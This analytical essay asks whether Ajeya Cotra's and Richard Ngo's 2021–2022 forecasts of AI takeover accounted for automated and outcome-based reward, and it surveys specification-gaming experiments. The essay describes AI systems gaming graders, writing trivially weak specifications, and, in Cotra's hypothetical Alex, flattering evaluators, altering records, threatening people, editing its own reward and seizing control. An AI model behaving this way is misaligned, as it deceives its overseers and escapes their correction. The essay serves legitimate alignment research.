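# What 2021–2022 AI risk forecasts said about automated and outcome-based reward signals

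## The forecasts and the kinds of reward signal

In 2021 and 2022, a handful of researchers argued that the ordinary way of training AI systems by reward could, if companies scaled it up far enough, produce systems that deceive people to get more reward and eventually take control from them. Many readers remember these texts as forecasts about AI fooling human raters. The cheating that drew the most notice from 2024 onward was different, because models passed automated checks, such as software tests, without doing the work the programmers wanted. Whether the forecasts left out such checks depends on what the writers said about where reward comes from. The usual label for what they supposedly missed, "automated and outcome-based" reward, also combines two questions that need separate answers: whether the reward is automated and whether it is based on outcomes.

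### Training by reward

The developers of a large language model usually begin with pretraining, in which they gradually adjust a neural network on a huge amount of text until it predicts well what comes next. Pretraining teaches the network a great deal but doesn't train it for a specific task. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score determines which tendencies get stronger. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the procedure in a September 2021 guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. In her account, the developer gives the model an example of the task and a numerical score for its attempt, called the reward. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the network's connections so that the attempt would have earned a higher reward. The developer repeats this millions or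 billions of times.

That loop works the same way wherever the number comes from. A person can type it in, a chess program can compute it from the final position, or a second neural network can estimate it. Here, *grader* means whatever produces the reward, and *reward signal* means the number itself. On long tasks the reward may arrive only at the end, and training then pushes the model to raise its total reward over the whole attempt, even if that means making moves that look poor at the time.

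Graders rarely check for everything the designer wanted, and reward hacking means exploiting that gap to get high reward. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model trained to write formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. The model earned reward when software called the Dafny verifier confirmed that the specification and code agreed. The model began writing specifications so weak that the code satisfied them trivially. The verifier made no error, but the researchers had set a test that weak specifications could pass.

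A model can fall into reward hacking without understanding that it is in training, but forecasters in 2021 and 2022 worried more about models that do understand this. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself, its training and the people or systems that grade it. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes a spectrum of situational awareness. Simple video-game characters are at the bottom. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is a little higher because it had some facts about its own origins but used them inconsistently. Laboratory mice are further up, followed by dogs that seem to know they can steal food when nobody is looking, and then schoolchildren. Cotra expected a model capable of automating science to be well above the schoolchildren, closer to a college student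 who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades. Such a model could play the training game, her term for knowingly doing whatever raises reward, including when that goes against its designers' intent.

### The texts

Cotra's September 2021 post, written for general readers, opens with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no good way of telling honest candidates from flatterers and schemers. Her July 2022 essay, also on Cold Takes, is much longer and follows a fictional company, Magma, as it trains a model called Alex.

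A month later, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, published *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022). Ngo's forum post of August 11, 2022 presents the report as a "concise introduction" for people who already know machine learning. It credits Cotra with the idea of walking through one illustrative training process. In the three phases of Ngo's version, models learn to plan toward goals, then pursue those goals with situational awareness, then carry them into situations that people can no longer supervise.

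Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined Ngo for later versions under the same title. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that had interviewed Ngo about the August report, directed its audience to a newer version from December 2022. The ICLR conference published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), a position paper according to its abstract.

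These texts are forecasts in a slightly loose sense, since they argue mostly about what would follow from a way of training. Cotra's central claim in a July 2022 essay is explicitly conditional, namely that AI systems are more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold. The first, "racing forward", is that companies try to train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity. The second, "HFDT scales far", is about human feedback on diverse tasks, Cotra's name for training one model on many hard tasks by reinforcement learning on "human feedback and other metrics of performance". It assumes that bigger models and harder tasks are enough for this method to produce a system that can do frontier research on its own. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work seriously on everyday good behavior but take only the most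 basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra found the "HFDT scales far" assumption plausible enough to examine but did not defend it. She adopted the "racing forward" and "naive safety effort" assumptions as a starting point for discussing prevention, not, she wrote, because she believed them.

The story of Alex is simpler than the future Cotra thought most likely. In the story, Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, closed off from the internet, and then releases it into a world that AI has hardly changed. Cotra expected slower progress, more division of labor among models, and no real separation between deploying one model and training the next. She thought there was a more than 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and that the sooner it came, the more its development would resemble the simple story. She also thought the argument would broadly apply to the scenarios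 she considered more likely.

Anyone who scores the essay against later events has to consider whether these conditions were met, and one of them, "HFDT scales far," includes the kind of reward signal. It is unclear whether a company that trains its models largely on automated checks meets that condition, because that depends on how broadly one reads "other metrics of performance."

### Who grades, and what the grader looks at

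When a model cheats on a software test, the reward it gets is both automated and outcome-based. It is automated because no person judged the particular case, and outcome-based because it depends on the result of the work, regardless of the steps that led to it. The opposite of outcome-based reward is process-based reward, where each step earns its own reward.

The contrast between steps and results drew new attention in 2022. That April, Ought, a research organization interested in using AI for reasoning, published *The spectrum* (2022), which describes how one might train systems for several tasks at the process-based and outcome-based ends. An outcome-based search engine adjusts itself until users rate its results highly. A process-based one follows a procedure its designers worked out in advance, which includes questions such as whether a page's author is an expert in the field. An outcome-based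 business adviser learns from business returns, while a process-based one imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. Ought puts both users' ratings, which are human judgments, and business returns, which are a measured quantity, at the outcome end, so the distinction does not depend on whether a person does the grading.

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which reported what they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used grade-school math problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program could easily check each result against the known answer. They had no reliable program for checking steps, so people read the solutions and marked the first major mistake. The choice of feedback made little difference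 to final answers. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% wrong, and a model trained to imitate full human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% of those from the answer-rewarded model contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% of those from the imitating model.

Programs can now grade steps too, at least in formal mathematics. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, take their rewards from Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs mechanically. Lean reports whether the whole proof holds and, if not, which tactic (a single step in a Lean proof) is the first faulty one.

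The reward model is another kind of grader. Developers can rarely afford to have people judge every attempt, so they collect a limited set of judgments, train a neural network to predict them, and use that network to grade the rest. With reward models included, every combination has an example.

| Grader | Grades the steps | Grades the result |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Annotators for Uesato and colleagues mark the first major mistake in a math solution | Users rate the documents that a search engine returns, as in Ought's example |
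| A program or a measured quantity | Lean checks each tactic of a proof for Kim and Yun | A program matches the final number against the known answer |
| A reward model | A network that learned from annotators' labels scores each step | A network that learned from raters' preferences scores a finished summary |

### Hard cases

When a test suite written by a programmer scores a model's code, the reward is automated. A person chose every test, but a computer runs them and counts the results, and nobody looks at the particular program the model submits. The reward is also outcome-based, because the tests check what the code does and not how the model came to write it. Human error enters earlier, through the tests the programmer did not think of. As *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a suite covers only a fraction of the possible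 inputs, so wrong code can pass.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is a verifier that checks code against a specification for all inputs. A model can still get bad code past the verifier by loosening the specification or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, so they added a separate audit. A submission that adds an unproved assumption scores at most −2, lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

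Their reward also shows that partial credit is not necessarily process-based reward. It gives credit for the share of proof obligations (the separate logical facts that the verifier has to establish) that a submission satisfies. This measures the finished program, and apart from small penalties for wasted turns, the route the model took makes no difference. Kim and Yun's step rewards are less purely process-based than the table suggests, because every tactic gets full marks if the whole proof passes.

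A reward model trained on human ratings is harder to classify. It makes more sense to call it human feedback, because it predicts what people would say about the case it is grading, which a test suite does not do. By the standard just applied to the test suite, though, it would count as automated, since no person is present when it grades. Its errors can also compound, because the raters may be wrong and the network may predict their ratings badly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a related complaint that networks that score steps are open to gaming. It says that verifiable rewards, the later name for rewards from automatic correctness checks, had eliminated this problem for results. That claim is too strong, because the model that wrote empty specifications for Dafny was gaming an automatic correctness check.

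A learned grader can also end up grading something its makers didn't intend. Uesato and colleagues trained a network only on whether final answers were right. Its scores agreed with annotators' judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They cautioned that this may be specific to math, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

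A reward can be both human feedback and outcome-based if a person assigns it according to results, like a manager who reads the sales figures, a comparison Cotra used in July 2022. If the manager always copies the figure, the manager's opinion has no effect and the reward is effectively automated. Otherwise, the reward can go wrong through either the manager or the figures. Cotra's 2021 post contains several of these mixed cases, including a financial adviser model that "gets high approval when it makes its customers a lot of money" and a journalism model that gets approval when many people read its articles. The adviser buys into Ponzi schemes whose returns only look good, which deceives whoever reads the accounts. The journalism model invents exciting stories that people really do read, so the readership figure is accurate but was the wrong thing to reward.

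Human feedback is also outcome-based when the person checks only the final answer, and replacing that person with a program then changes very little. In one problem from the DeepMind study, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It gave the right answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". A person checking only the answer and a string-matching program would both have marked it correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a later comparison of process and outcome supervision, identifies false positives as the main weakness of final-answer checking, but acknowledges that its own math dataset probably overstates the problem. Uesato and colleagues also note that a person who is supposed to judge the steps may instead defer to the outcome, in which case the reward only appears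 to be process-based.

Some exploits depend on the type of grader, and others on what the grader checks. Flattery works on people, and perhaps on a network that imitates them, but not on a compiler. Any grader that checks only answers will accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

### Three readings

The complaint that the forecasts missed automated rewards could mean several things. On the strictest reading, the writers excluded them. HFDT would then mean training on human judgments alone, and a model that cheats a test suite would be evidence neither for nor against the scenario. This reading is hard to maintain for Cotra's essay, because her definition names other metrics besides human feedback, and Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay restate the approach as training with "a variety of human feedback and automated rewards". The reading might still hold for another text, or for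 a particular step in the argument.

Alternatively, the writers may have mentioned automated signals only in passing, including them in lists and examples for completeness. Their argument for expecting a takeover would then be just as strong without those mentions. They would deserve some credit for describing training accurately, but very little for anticipating the later exploits.

Another possible reading is that the writers included automated signals but did not argue about them. On this reading, they thought automated rewards would be a real part of training, but they took the danger of such rewards as known and focused on human feedback, where they expected disagreement. Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals from October 2021, partly fits this reading. Cotra wrote that training powerful models to maximize simple metrics such as quarterly profits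 "could be risky", called human feedback "significantly safer", and spent most of the document on the shortcomings of human feedback and ways to improve it. But the document also has a paragraph on how a model might game the profit figure, by stealing money or by manipulating whoever keeps the records, so at most it argues less about such rewards than about human feedback. Quarterly profit is also a measured outcome, unlike a test suite, and a text could discuss rewards for results at length while saying almost nothing about programs as graders.

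A passing mention and an unargued inclusion can be difficult to tell apart, because in both cases the writer says little about automated rewards. It helps to check whether the writer gives a reason for the short treatment, and whether the argument still works when a program replaces the human grader. It will still work if it requires only that the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing, but not if it requires the grader to have political biases.

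## Where rewards come from in Cotra's 2022 scenario

Cotra's July 2022 essay mentions the source of Alex's rewards more than a dozen times, in the main text, footnotes and appendices. Many of these mentions take up only half a sentence, and several of the clearest are in the footnotes. They make it easy to check the strictest reading, that the forecasters left automated rewards out altogether.

### The definition

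Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* defines HFDT as combining human feedback with "other metrics of performance". Its example tasks include software development, novel-writing, game play and forecasting. Of these, only novel-writing clearly needs a human to judge the result. A computer can keep score in a game, and anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known.

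In a footnote to the words "human feedback", Cotra explains what the other metrics might be. She writes that the approach doesn't rely exclusively on human feedback, and that she chose the name to highlight how central human judgments are to it. She expected developers to combine human feedback with automated reward signals, such as whether the AI's code compiles and how much computation the AI used on the task. She says she will focus on the dangers of human feedback because researchers disagreed more about those, but this focus doesn't narrow the definition.

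The compiler example fits the scheme of graders from the first section. A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It checks only the finished code. The computation example is harder to classify. The reward is automated, because a machine measures the amount of computation, but that amount is a resource the work uses rather than a result of the work. A reward that includes it depends on how the model worked, but only through the total, because nobody judges the separate steps.

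### One total for every kind of reward

Alex first learns to predict what it will see next, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer, and then starts reinforcement learning. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, consists of many small timesteps. At each one, Alex sees the screen, presses a key, sees the new screen and sometimes gets a reward. Cotra writes that the rewards can come from "human judgments, a game engine, outputs of other models, etc".

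Cotra's list almost exactly matches the three kinds of grader in the first section: a person, a program and a model. But "outputs of other models" is broader than "reward model", because it would also cover a model that grades by following written instructions, without any training on human ratings.

Cotra describes in words what training does with these rewards, and the standard formula is short. If *r*ₜ is the reward at timestep *t* and *T* is the last timestep of the episode, training pushes Alex at time *t* to increase

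*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ*r*_T

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Nothing in this sum records who awarded a point. If Alex loses one point from a reviewer who dislikes its coding style and gains two at the same moment for a faster program, training strengthens whatever it did.

A reward that arrives in the middle of an episode can be outcome-based rather than process-based, as when a game engine awards points for results during a match.

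### The five example tasks

Cotra describes the basic version of HFDT as choosing tasks and reward signals that get Alex to behave in ways people judge to be desirable, "based on inspecting actions and their outcomes". People choose the signals and may also do the grading. She then gives five example tasks that together include thirteen things that could raise or lower Alex's reward.

| Task | What affects the reward | Grader | What the grader looks at |
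|---|---|---|---|
| Math puzzles | How close the answer is to correct | People | Result |
| Math puzzles | Speed, or economy in computation, human help or lines of proof | A measured quantity | Mostly the cost of the work |
| Games | Score | A program | Result |
| Games | Probability of winning | Not stated | Expected result |
| Games | Whether the play looks sensible or intelligent | Human experts | Steps |
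| Games | Whether Alex cheated | Not stated | Steps |
| Software | How efficiently the code runs | A measured quantity | Result |
| Software | Bugs | An interpreter, a compiler or a human reviewer | Result |
| Software | Style and good practice | People | Result |
| Answering questions | Whether the answer seems true and helpful | People | Result |
| Business advice | How reasonable and promising the idea sounds | People | The plan, before anyone knows how it turns out |
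| Business advice | How well things go when people follow the advice | Not stated | Result |
| Business advice | Whether the plan is illegal or immoral | Not stated | The plan |

People alone grade five of the thirteen tasks. A program or a measurement supplies the reward for three, and in one more, bugs can affect the reward through either a program or a person. Cotra doesn't say who or what grades the other four. Answering questions is the only task in which the whole reward depends on what people believe.

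When Alex works on math puzzles, such as problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Cotra has people judge how close its answer is to correct. Only speed and economy are measured automatically. This is odd, because math seems well suited to automatic checking. In a DeepMind study later that year comparing process-based and outcome-based feedback, a program matched final answers against known ones. Perhaps Cotra had proofs in mind, which Olympiad problems often require and which are harder to check by machine than a number. Giving partial credit for a nearly correct answer also takes some judgment.

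Cotra also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, and in a comment there she gives winning games and proving theorems as examples of "fully automated rewards".

The software task comes closest to the cheating on software tests that drew attention later, but Cotra never mentions unit tests or test suites under any name. She mentions compilers and interpreters, which run code directly. Both can catch code that breaks the rules of the language or crashes, but they miss code that runs smoothly and returns the wrong answer, because they have no information about what the code was supposed to do. A test suite contains at least part of the programmer's intention, as expected outputs, and a model can cheat by producing those outputs without solving the intended problem.

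The automatic checks in Cotra's example are therefore weaker than the ones that models later exploited. A program that does nothing would pass all of them, because it compiles, doesn't crash and runs very fast. A human reviewer in her example would presumably object to it. Cotra doesn't discuss this problem, and she describes the graders for software in a single sentence.

Of the five examples, games are where Cotra most clearly recognizes that an automated score can reward the wrong behavior. In some games, Alex may see a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and winning that way may earn it much less reward than losing honestly. A game engine that reports only who won wouldn't reveal the cheating, so Magma would need another check on how Alex played.

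The business task combines process-based and outcome-based rewards, the two ends of a spectrum that Ought had described a few months earlier. Evaluators reward Alex for ideas that sound promising, which Ought would put at the process end because nobody knows the results yet. They also reward it for the results when people act on those ideas. Cotra doesn't say whether a person judges those results or Magma just uses a figure such as revenue.

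### Deferring to a score

Immediately after the five tasks, Cotra cautions against taking the name HFDT too literally. Alex's rewards don't necessarily come only from people's subjective judgments of what it did. Evaluators may sometimes "defer entirely to an automated reward", such as a game score, provided they have dealt with problems like cheating. She compares this to a boss reading the sales figures.

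The comparison to a boss who relies heavily on sales volume is inexact, because the boss can still mark down someone who hit the target by lying to customers, while an evaluator who defers entirely to the score no longer judges individual games. Cotra still writes as if this evaluator gives the reward. So when she refers elsewhere to evaluators rewarding Alex, the wording alone doesn't show whether a person looked at that attempt.

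Automated rewards also appear when she explains why she calls this version of HFDT the "baseline". It only combines techniques that developers had already used to train leading models, and she lists four of them:

- predicting the next word or image, as in GPT-3
- imitating people, as in the early training of AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers had used to train models to follow instructions and to answer questions by searching the internet
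- reinforcement learning from automated rewards, which she says "has a longer history" and had produced many game-playing bots

This is stronger evidence than the compiler example that the baseline includes automated rewards, because here they are part of the method. Cotra also gives two examples of strategies outside the baseline: feedback on a model's internal computation, and advanced versions of techniques such as debate, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. She excludes them because nobody had yet used them successfully to train a leading model, a standard that automated rewards had met years before.

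In an appendix, Cotra suggests going further than the baseline by instructing evaluators to base reward "primarily or entirely" on whether the model followed honest procedures, instead of on whether it got good results. In the baseline, then, good results earn a substantial part of the reward, whoever or whatever grades them. The steps Alex takes also count for something, as when experts watch its games.

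In Cotra's scenario, automated signals mainly measure how capable Alex is, and people judge whether it behaves well. When Magma trains Alex to behave safely, the people who determine its rewards try to encourage ethical and helpful behavior and discourage harm and deceit. If they find that Alex still deceives people in some situations, they can change its training data or instruct evaluators to penalize deception more heavily. Cotra doesn't mention any automated reward for good behavior.

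Cotra also refers to both kinds of grader when she explains how Alex would learn that it is in training. She writes that "much" of its reward comes from human evaluations, so it gets plenty of information about what evaluators like. Magma also wants Alex to do machine-learning research, including writing automated reward signals for other models, so Alex would be an expert on automatic graders.

### Earning reward in the laboratory and outside it

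Early in the essay, Cotra summarizes the story in a table with a row for "Sources of rewards". The row lists ways for Alex to earn reward, so it gives only indirect evidence about who or what grades Alex. While Alex is still in the laboratory, it can earn reward by doing well on training tasks, such as winning games or proving theorems, and by being useful to people. It can also earn reward by cultivating a friendly and trustworthy image, telling people what they want to hear, or making them think it did a better job than it did.

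A program could grade the games and the theorems. But all the manipulative methods Cotra lists for the laboratory target people, and she gives no example there of Alex fooling a game engine or a compiler. Her summary of honest and dishonest ways to succeed thus includes automated rewards only among the honest ones.

Once Magma releases Alex, the model can earn reward by delivering profits or discoveries, by arranging events or altering records so that the outcomes look good, by threatening people, or by gaining direct access to the reward and editing it. Altered records would fool an automatic check on the accounts as easily as a manager who reads them. Editing the reward bypasses grading, so it works against any kind of grader.

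### Rewards after release

Magma continues to train Alex after release. It connects a huge number of copies to the internet, gives them research to do, and keeps adjusting the model according to how well they do it. In a footnote that appears twice in the essay, Cotra says what the rewards might be in this phase. Magma could use more human feedback and automated signals, "as well as more outcomes-based signals". She gives four examples of these:

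- the compute efficiency of the chips that the copies design
- the performance of new models that they train
- whether experiments bear out their scientific hypotheses
- how much money they make for Magma per day

Cotra mentions automated signals and outcome-based signals separately, so she was distinguishing two properties that the later complaint treats as one. All four examples reward results, but they need different graders. A standard benchmark can measure a chip or a model without human judgment, while a scientist may have to decide whether an experiment confirmed a hypothesis. The daily earnings come from accounts, whose reliability depends on who keeps them.

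She also writes that the copies will still get rewards "based on humans' evaluation of their performance". Her comparison with the boss suggests that Magma's staff do this evaluation largely by looking at figures, which would reconcile the statement with the four measured outcomes.

In Cotra's scenario, Magma's researchers rely more and more on numerical measures to set rewards. Copies of the AI model work much faster than people, and some of their research improves chips and training methods, which increases both their number and their abilities. Cotra compares the researchers trying to follow this progress to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make in a given quarter. Instead, they base rewards on crude observations, such as whether people seem to be better off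 and whether profits are rising.

In this part of the story the graders are still people, but they can understand less of what the AI systems do. When they can't follow individual decisions, they can only reward what those decisions seem to lead to. This is the essay's clearest prediction about outcome-based reward. The more AI systems do, the more their reward depends on results, whether or not anyone would have preferred to reward good procedure. The question about profits can be answered by measurement, so a company could easily automate that part. Whether people seem to be better off is a matter of judgment, and Alex can influence how things look to the graders.

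Results often arrive late, so it is not obvious how they could affect training. In the comments on LessWrong, Peter McCluskey objected that a company in a hurry would favor training it could finish quickly, so Alex would learn to care about near-term results. Cotra replied that Magma could avoid the delay by giving a provisional reward and correcting it afterwards. In another comment, she explained that Alex would take an action at time *t* and get the reward *r*ₜ. If people noticed at time *t* + *k* that the action deserved a different reward, they would go back, change the number and rerun the training update.

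In this way, an hour-long episode could earn a reward that depends on events long after it ended. Cotra thought companies would do this by default because it would make their models more capable and better at planning ahead. A reward initially based on one evaluator's impression could then gradually come to be based on results.

Cotra also considers what "maximizing reward" would mean for a model powerful enough to seize control. Alex might care about the number that a Magma datacenter records, the number that certain people enter, or whether those people believe it is doing a good job. The datacenter records a number whatever kind of grader produces it. In footnotes, Cotra allows that a computer might calculate the reward from video or written feedback, and that people might show approval by looking happy in front of a camera. A reward that software computes from someone's smile is hard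 to classify because nobody chooses the number, but it is closer to human feedback than to a compiler check because it measures a human reaction to the case at hand.

### What falls outside HFDT

Cotra excludes one kind of reward scheme, "100% automated reward signals". She writes that HFDT is not the only way to develop transformative AI, and her second footnote lists such signals among the alternatives. A company might also train many small, specialized models and chain them together by hand, or program the system directly without any training.

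A training run graded only by programs is not human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Cotra's "HFDT scales far" assumption doesn't apply to it, and neither does her central claim about takeover, which depends on that assumption. If a company built a dangerous system this way, that would neither confirm nor refute her claim.

Cotra excluded runs trained on fully automated rewards and her essay doesn't work out a scenario for them, but she didn't think they were safe. In the footnote to "human feedback", she reports that many researchers agreed that fully automated signals carry a high risk of misalignment, and she considered human feedback an improvement on them. In her LessWrong comment, she describes training on a collection of fully automated rewards as one of the "even-worse alternatives" to human feedback.

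Cotra gives no threshold for how much human feedback a run needs to count as HFDT. Suppose a company trains a model on a thousand tasks, and programs grade all but one of them. The second footnote doesn't exclude this run, because the rewards are not 100% automated. But Cotra also writes that she expects human feedback "to play an essential role", and feedback on one task in a thousand hardly amounts to that. So a run with mostly automated rewards and a little human feedback doesn't fit her definition, but the footnote doesn't exclude it either.

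In an appendix on computer security, Cotra explains that the main text treats Alex's reward as under the control of particular people, "who either deliver reward directly or write code that delivers reward". On this view, a programmer who writes a test suite is also a kind of evaluator. This may help with interpreting some of her sentences about evaluators, but it can't settle what counts as human feedback. People wrote nearly every reward program in existence, so if writing the program were enough, almost no rewards would be 100% automated, and there would have been little point in listing such rewards as an alternative.

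Reward models are easier to classify, because their scores stand in for human judgments. Cotra lists other models' outputs among Alex's normal sources of reward, and nothing in the essay suggests she would count a run graded by a reward model as fully automated.

Companies may also divide training into stages, with human feedback in one and only automated rewards in another. Cotra doesn't discuss this case, but she describes Alex's reinforcement learning as a single process that covers every task, so it makes more sense to apply her definition of HFDT to the whole of a model's training than to each stage. On that interpretation, an automated stage would be part of HFDT if human feedback played an essential role in another stage.

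The appendices on Cold Takes restate the forecast's condition as training with "human feedback and automated rewards", treating the two equally. If developers keep scaling up such training, Cotra expects an AI takeover eventually, even if they test for unintended behavior and modify the training to remove it.

Cotra treated automated and outcome-based rewards as normal parts of HFDT, so the strictest reading is wrong to exclude them. A model that learned from both human ratings and test suites, and cheated on the tests, would be the kind of model she was writing about, even though test suites are not among her examples. Only a training run with no human feedback is clearly outside her scenario.

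## What experiments had shown by 2022 about gaming each kind of grader

When Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* reported in July 2022 that many researchers considered fully automated reward signals risky, there were already many documented cases of programs rewarding the wrong behavior. There was much less evidence about human graders. Two careful experiments, one on reward models and one on rewarding steps instead of results, came out that October and November, too late for her essay.

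### Programmed rewards

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described a list of around 60 cases in which an AI system met the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers intended. They compiled the list from older lists and other researchers' contributions.

In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. That face is high when the block sits on top of another, but also when the block lies upside down on the table. Flipping the block was easier than stacking it, so the arm learned to flip it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that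 are easy to miss in advance.

Another case comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the way to help it learn. The boat went in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. Extra rewards of this kind, called reward shaping, can change which strategy earns the most. They avoid this if they are "potential-based", meaning roughly that each position has a fixed value and the boat earns the difference in value when it moves. A full circle then earns no extra reward because the boat ends where it began, whereas the green blocks gave a reward on every lap.

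In both cases the program computed the reward correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to reward. Other cases on the list involve faulty software. One simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics wrongly allowed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the same problem could arise outside simulators, for example if a traffic system relied on the false assumption that its infrastructure has no security holes.

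A list of failures doesn't show how common failure is, since nobody collects the runs that went well. Krakovna and colleagues also expected the problem to grow as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained systems of different strengths on a proxy reward, which stood in for the imperfect measure a designer might use, and then scored them on a separate "true" reward. They tested nine proxies in four simulated settings: highway traffic, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid.

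| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
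| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some level of capability as the system switched to a different strategy. It fell in one of the four cases where the proxy only gave some factor the wrong weight, compared with four of the five where the proxy used a different measure or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to show that getting the weights wrong generally does less harm than measuring the wrong thing.

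The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cars all travel at 27 meters per second while one of them merges. If that car stands still and the other nineteen speed up to 30, the average rises from 27 to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

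Most of these proxies were reasonable stand-ins for the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards across 30 runs of each trained system and usually found a strong positive correlation. The correlation was negative only in the highway case with average speed. Training on a proxy can therefore fail to achieve the true aim even when the two usually rise and fall together.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of "true" aim. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because early restrictions might be politically damaging. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. At the study's prices of $1,350 for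 an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin must have exceeded about 4,200 units for each visit avoided. A patient with good insurance might still prefer the proxy aim of lower medical risk.

Pan and colleagues mostly varied network size, by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some settings, longer training, finer control over actions and better information produced similar results. In Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky movement, both rewards rose at first, but further training lowered the true one. They also tried to detect the bad strategies automatically by comparing each system's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

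The study did not involve language models. Its networks were tiny (one trusted traffic controller had a single hidden layer of four units) and had no information about who had set their reward, or why. The study supports the claim that stronger optimization makes a flawed formula more dangerous, and that the danger can appear without warning. It provides no evidence on whether a model that understands its own training would look for such flaws.

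### Human judgment

The usual example of a system that fooled its human graders is a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. OpenAI described it in *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post of June 13, 2017 by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. The hand moved between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from the evaluators' viewpoint. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

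Later texts often credit the example to a 2017 paper on the same method by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, but that paper doesn't contain it. Krakovna and colleagues cite the paper as their source. A footnote in a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton links to the blog post but labels the link with the names of the paper's authors. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in a version of their paper that discusses GPT-4, credit "Amodei et al.", which fits the blog post. The post describes the example in a few sentences and an animation, and gives no figures for how often the behavior happened.

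In the method that the post and the paper share, people choose the better of two clips, each a second or two long, and the robot trains on a reward model fitted to their choices. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

For *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this is about 73%.

The robot hand's reward came from a network, but the mistake probably began with the human graders, who couldn't see how far the hand was from the ball. Giving them better depth cues solved the problem. The robot could learn this behavior without any notion of a camera or an evaluator, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The case is therefore poor evidence about deliberate deception, though it is good evidence that human graders reward appearances.

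The same experiments gave reasons to prefer human feedback to a formula. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and that formula produced a less elegant backflip. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, and a system trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm.

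For language models, the best evidence about human graders by 2022 was a remark in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) that hired labelers in an earlier project had approved of summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labelers more thoroughly, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

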